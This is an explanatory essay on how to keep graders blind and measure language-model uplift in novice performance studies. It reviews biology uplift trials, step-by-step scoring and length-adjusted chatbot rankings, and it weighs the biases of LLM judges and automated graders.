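*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. The group randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

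The two arms worked in separate spaces, so someone had to know who was in which arm. Active Site told two couriers, who collected the samples but had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analyzing the data. Each sample carried a participant's code instead of a name. The assessors received samples from both arms in mixed batches, so the time of arrival would not reveal the arm.

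Instruments then compared most samples with fixed criteria. In the liquid-measuring task, for example, a machine measured how much light a series of dye solutions absorbed, and participants passed if their error was at most 5% for every solution. The solutions contained no writing that could reveal a participant's arm, and an assessor who guessed it anyway could hardly change the reading.

Blinding was still useful because people made some of the decisions. After the trial, but before learning which participants were in which arm, the researchers lowered the passing level for one task because the supplied materials had limited what participants could produce. If they had known the arms, they could have picked a level that favored one of them. For two tasks, participants also submitted files or figures that staff checked, so the assessors may have seen a few traces of style.

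Only 4 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and 5 in the control arm (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the LLM arm had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 of its 39 four-hour sessions, so Active Site paid for more than 22,000 hours of their time, and it also had to equip and staff a laboratory. Even so, the trial had little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Active Site had expected 19% of the control arm and 40% of the LLM arm to finish the core tasks. At the control arm's observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

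In the compost study, scoring plans only as pass or fail would make uplift harder to detect, especially if few plans passed. With 60 plans per arm, a true uplift of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing average scores would detect the uplift about 78% of the time. Recording only whether each plan reached 5.5 would lower that chance to about 60%. With a pass mark of 9, which about 2% of control plans and 7% of LLM-arm plans would reach, it would fall to about 20%.

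Tracking intermediate steps recovers some of the lost information but can reintroduce human judgment. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM arm as having requested the correct materials for one task, but many had requested other items along with the correct ones. The reanalysis, based on participants' notebooks, found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Because notebooks are written, anyone who judges them can again encounter style cues.

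Laboratory trials are also slow. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back.

### Choosing from a list of answers

Multiple-choice questions are a much cheaper way to keep writing style from unblinding graders, because a selected answer looks the same whether or not the participant used a model. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The study gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight tests, with or without access to language models. In five of the tests, participants chose from listed answers.

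The other tests included short written answers, coding tasks and a long virology task that the researchers scored with a rubric. The paper doesn't state who graded the written answers or whether those graders knew which arm each participant was in. Participants' separate notes could easily have revealed the arm. Notes from the LLM arm were about 38 words longer after statistical adjustment and contained more step-by-step lists. The instructions also asked people in that arm to describe how they had used the model, so graders should never see such notes.

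Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Active Site's participants used many of the same models but showed no clear benefit on the core tasks. Both studies largely avoided style cues, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks, because one had participants answer questions and the other had them carry out a procedure.

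Multiple-choice questions can also change how much help the model provides. The options give control participants hints they would not have when writing a plan. One control participant described searching the internet for each option and eliminating the wrong ones. Among participants with model access, 80.5% asked a model directly for an answer. In the compost study, asking "Which of these layouts gives a fair comparison?" would test whether people can recognize a good layout, or get a chatbot to recognize it, but not whether they would think of one.

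### Restricting what participants can submit

An answer form with fixed fields keeps the written plan but removes introductions, closing remarks, and differences in layout and order. Vocabulary, precision and the length of each entry can still reveal which arm a participant was in. The fields can also give control participants ideas they would otherwise have got only from the model. Suppose 30% of control participants and 70% of the LLM arm would think of mixing the pots along the windowsill. If the form asks "How will you arrange the pots?", those shares might rise to 60% and 80%, halving the uplift on that item. General fields such as "Step", "Quantity" and "Reason" give participants fewer ideas.

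A plain-text rule removes bold type and headings with few drawbacks. The submission page should also delete the asterisks and hash signs that can remain when someone pastes a chatbot's answer, because those symbols would be an even clearer cue. The rule doesn't change word choice, grammar or length. Participants can't submit tables, which matters if a clear table is part of the help the study is meant to measure.

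A word limit can leave graders almost as able to guess the arm from a plan's length. In the earlier example, control plans averaged 400 words and LLM-arm plans 520, with a standard deviation of 150. Suppose the organizers set a limit of 400 words and everyone above it cuts their plan to exactly 400. Then 79% of LLM-arm plans and 50% of control plans would be at the limit. Guessing "LLM" for plans at the limit and "control" for the rest would be right 64% of the time, compared with 66% for the best length-based guess without a limit. The difference would be harder to notice, though, because the average gap would shrink from 120 words to about 40.

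A limit of 250 words would reduce correct guesses to 56%, since most control plans would also reach the limit. But it would leave little room for the extra details that a model might contribute. It could also increase the uplift, because a chatbot can help its users fit more into 250 words.

### Scoring one step at a time

Instead of restricting the plans, the organizers could have an assistant copy each plan's steps into a table, with short entries for actions, quantities and times. A horticulturist would then score all 120 watering instructions in random order, then all 120 descriptions of where to put the pots. The table hides headings, polish and total length, and scoring one part at a time prevents a good impression of one part from raising the score of another. This method also avoids the risk that a model rewriting the whole plan could invent connections between steps.

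The grader can still see how precise a plan is and whether its ideas are unusual, and the assistant still sees the original style. If a control participant writes "keep them damp", the assistant has to decide whether that counts as a watering instruction. An assistant who is more generous to polished plans would pass that bias on to the grader.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a related approach with 393 people, who read a set of documents and wrote an essay recommending a decision. The essay score depended mainly on the arguments they drew from the documents, not on their writing skill. People who had a model from the start scored higher than those who began without one when the time limit was 10 minutes, but lower when it was 30 minutes. If the scores had depended mainly on a chatbot's style, early access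 would probably have raised them under both time limits.

Their method depends on the documents containing all the relevant arguments, but a plan can include a good step that is missing from the scoring list. Scoring steps separately can also miss how they fit together. For example, a plan might give correct watering instructions but schedule the measurement of seedlings before the seeds have sprouted. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, list the sequence of steps among the unsolved problems in designing rubrics for laboratory protocols.

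### Adjusting scores for length

Researchers could also leave the plans alone and correct the scores statistically. People who compare chatbots already correct for answer length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaEval, an automated test, a model's win rate is the share of 805 requests for which a version of GPT-4 picks its answer over a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model had a win rate of 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

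They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. Setting the difference in length to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. After this adjustment, the two win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to the one based on human votes at Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models (the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98).

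Chatbot Arena adopted a similar method for its ranking. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The size of such effects depends on the kind of text. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site stopped adjusting its ranking of search answers by default because style affected them differently than it affected ordinary chat.

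Comparing two chatbots at equal length is reasonable if length is just a default that a user can change with one instruction. But in an uplift study, access to the model causes the extra length. If some of the extra words describe useful steps, adjusting for length removes part of the uplift.

Suppose LLM-arm plans in the compost study are 120 words longer and score 1.0 point higher. Within each arm, every additional 100 words goes with an extra 0.5 points. The regression attributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 points to length and reports an adjusted uplift of 0.4. Whether that is correct depends on why longer plans score higher:

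| Why longer plans score higher | Points due to a preference for length | True uplift in content | Adjusted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders like long plans | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half preference, half useful content | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Longer plans contain more useful steps | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The scores and word counts could be identical in all three cases, so the regression cannot show which one occurred. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, since longer chatbot answers may also be better.

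Diligent participants in either arm may write longer and better plans, so the 0.5 points per 100 words may partly reflect diligence. If a chatbot's extra words are padding that graders ignore, the adjustment would still subtract 0.6 points for them.

The adjustment can also overrate short, poor work. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the much better ones that were close to the baseline's in length. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9% because it treated the losses as an effect of length. An added safeguard reduced this to 12.2%. A control participant who writes only three lines because they have run out of ideas could benefit in the same way.

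Adjustments for length are hard to interpret. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using Microsoft's Copilot with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. A language model graded the participants' documents, and its scores were sensitive to length. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the part of the effect linked to word count from the rest. Even a precise estimate of that part could not show whether length itself raised the scores or the longer documents had better content.

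Measuring the preference for length directly would be safer. The organizers could add 120 words of harmless background to a random half of the practice plans, without changing any steps. If the padding raised scores by 0.1 points, they would have reason to subtract about 0.1 from the uplift instead of 0.6. This correction would still leave the error from graders' beliefs about AI help, which length explains only in part.

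### Automated graders

A language model can grade the plans without being told anything about the arms. But it may recognize AI writing from the text, as Claude Fable 5.2 did for most of the documents in Desai and colleagues' test. Style may also affect its grades even if it doesn't consider who wrote the text. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji), people and language models judged deliberately flawed answers, and rated those with factual errors higher than those that were too short or had grammatical errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

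Agreement between automated graders is weak evidence that their scores are right, because two models that both score long documents too highly can still agree closely. In Farach and colleagues' experiment, scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.92, which doesn't rule out a shared bias of this kind.

Detailed rubrics may help. Persaud and colleagues, at RAND, built an automated grader for laboratory protocols and found in preliminary tests that it matched human experts when both used the rubrics. They say its accuracy needs more rigorous study. The grader scored protocols written by language models, so its performance doesn't show whether it would grade a person's hurried notes fairly.

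The main advantage of an automated grader is that researchers can test it quickly. They can have it score hundreds of compost plans, each with and without headings, padding or a false label. A precise label test that would take human graders weeks could take an afternoon. The results would apply only to that automated grader, though, and the horticulturists might react differently to the same changes.
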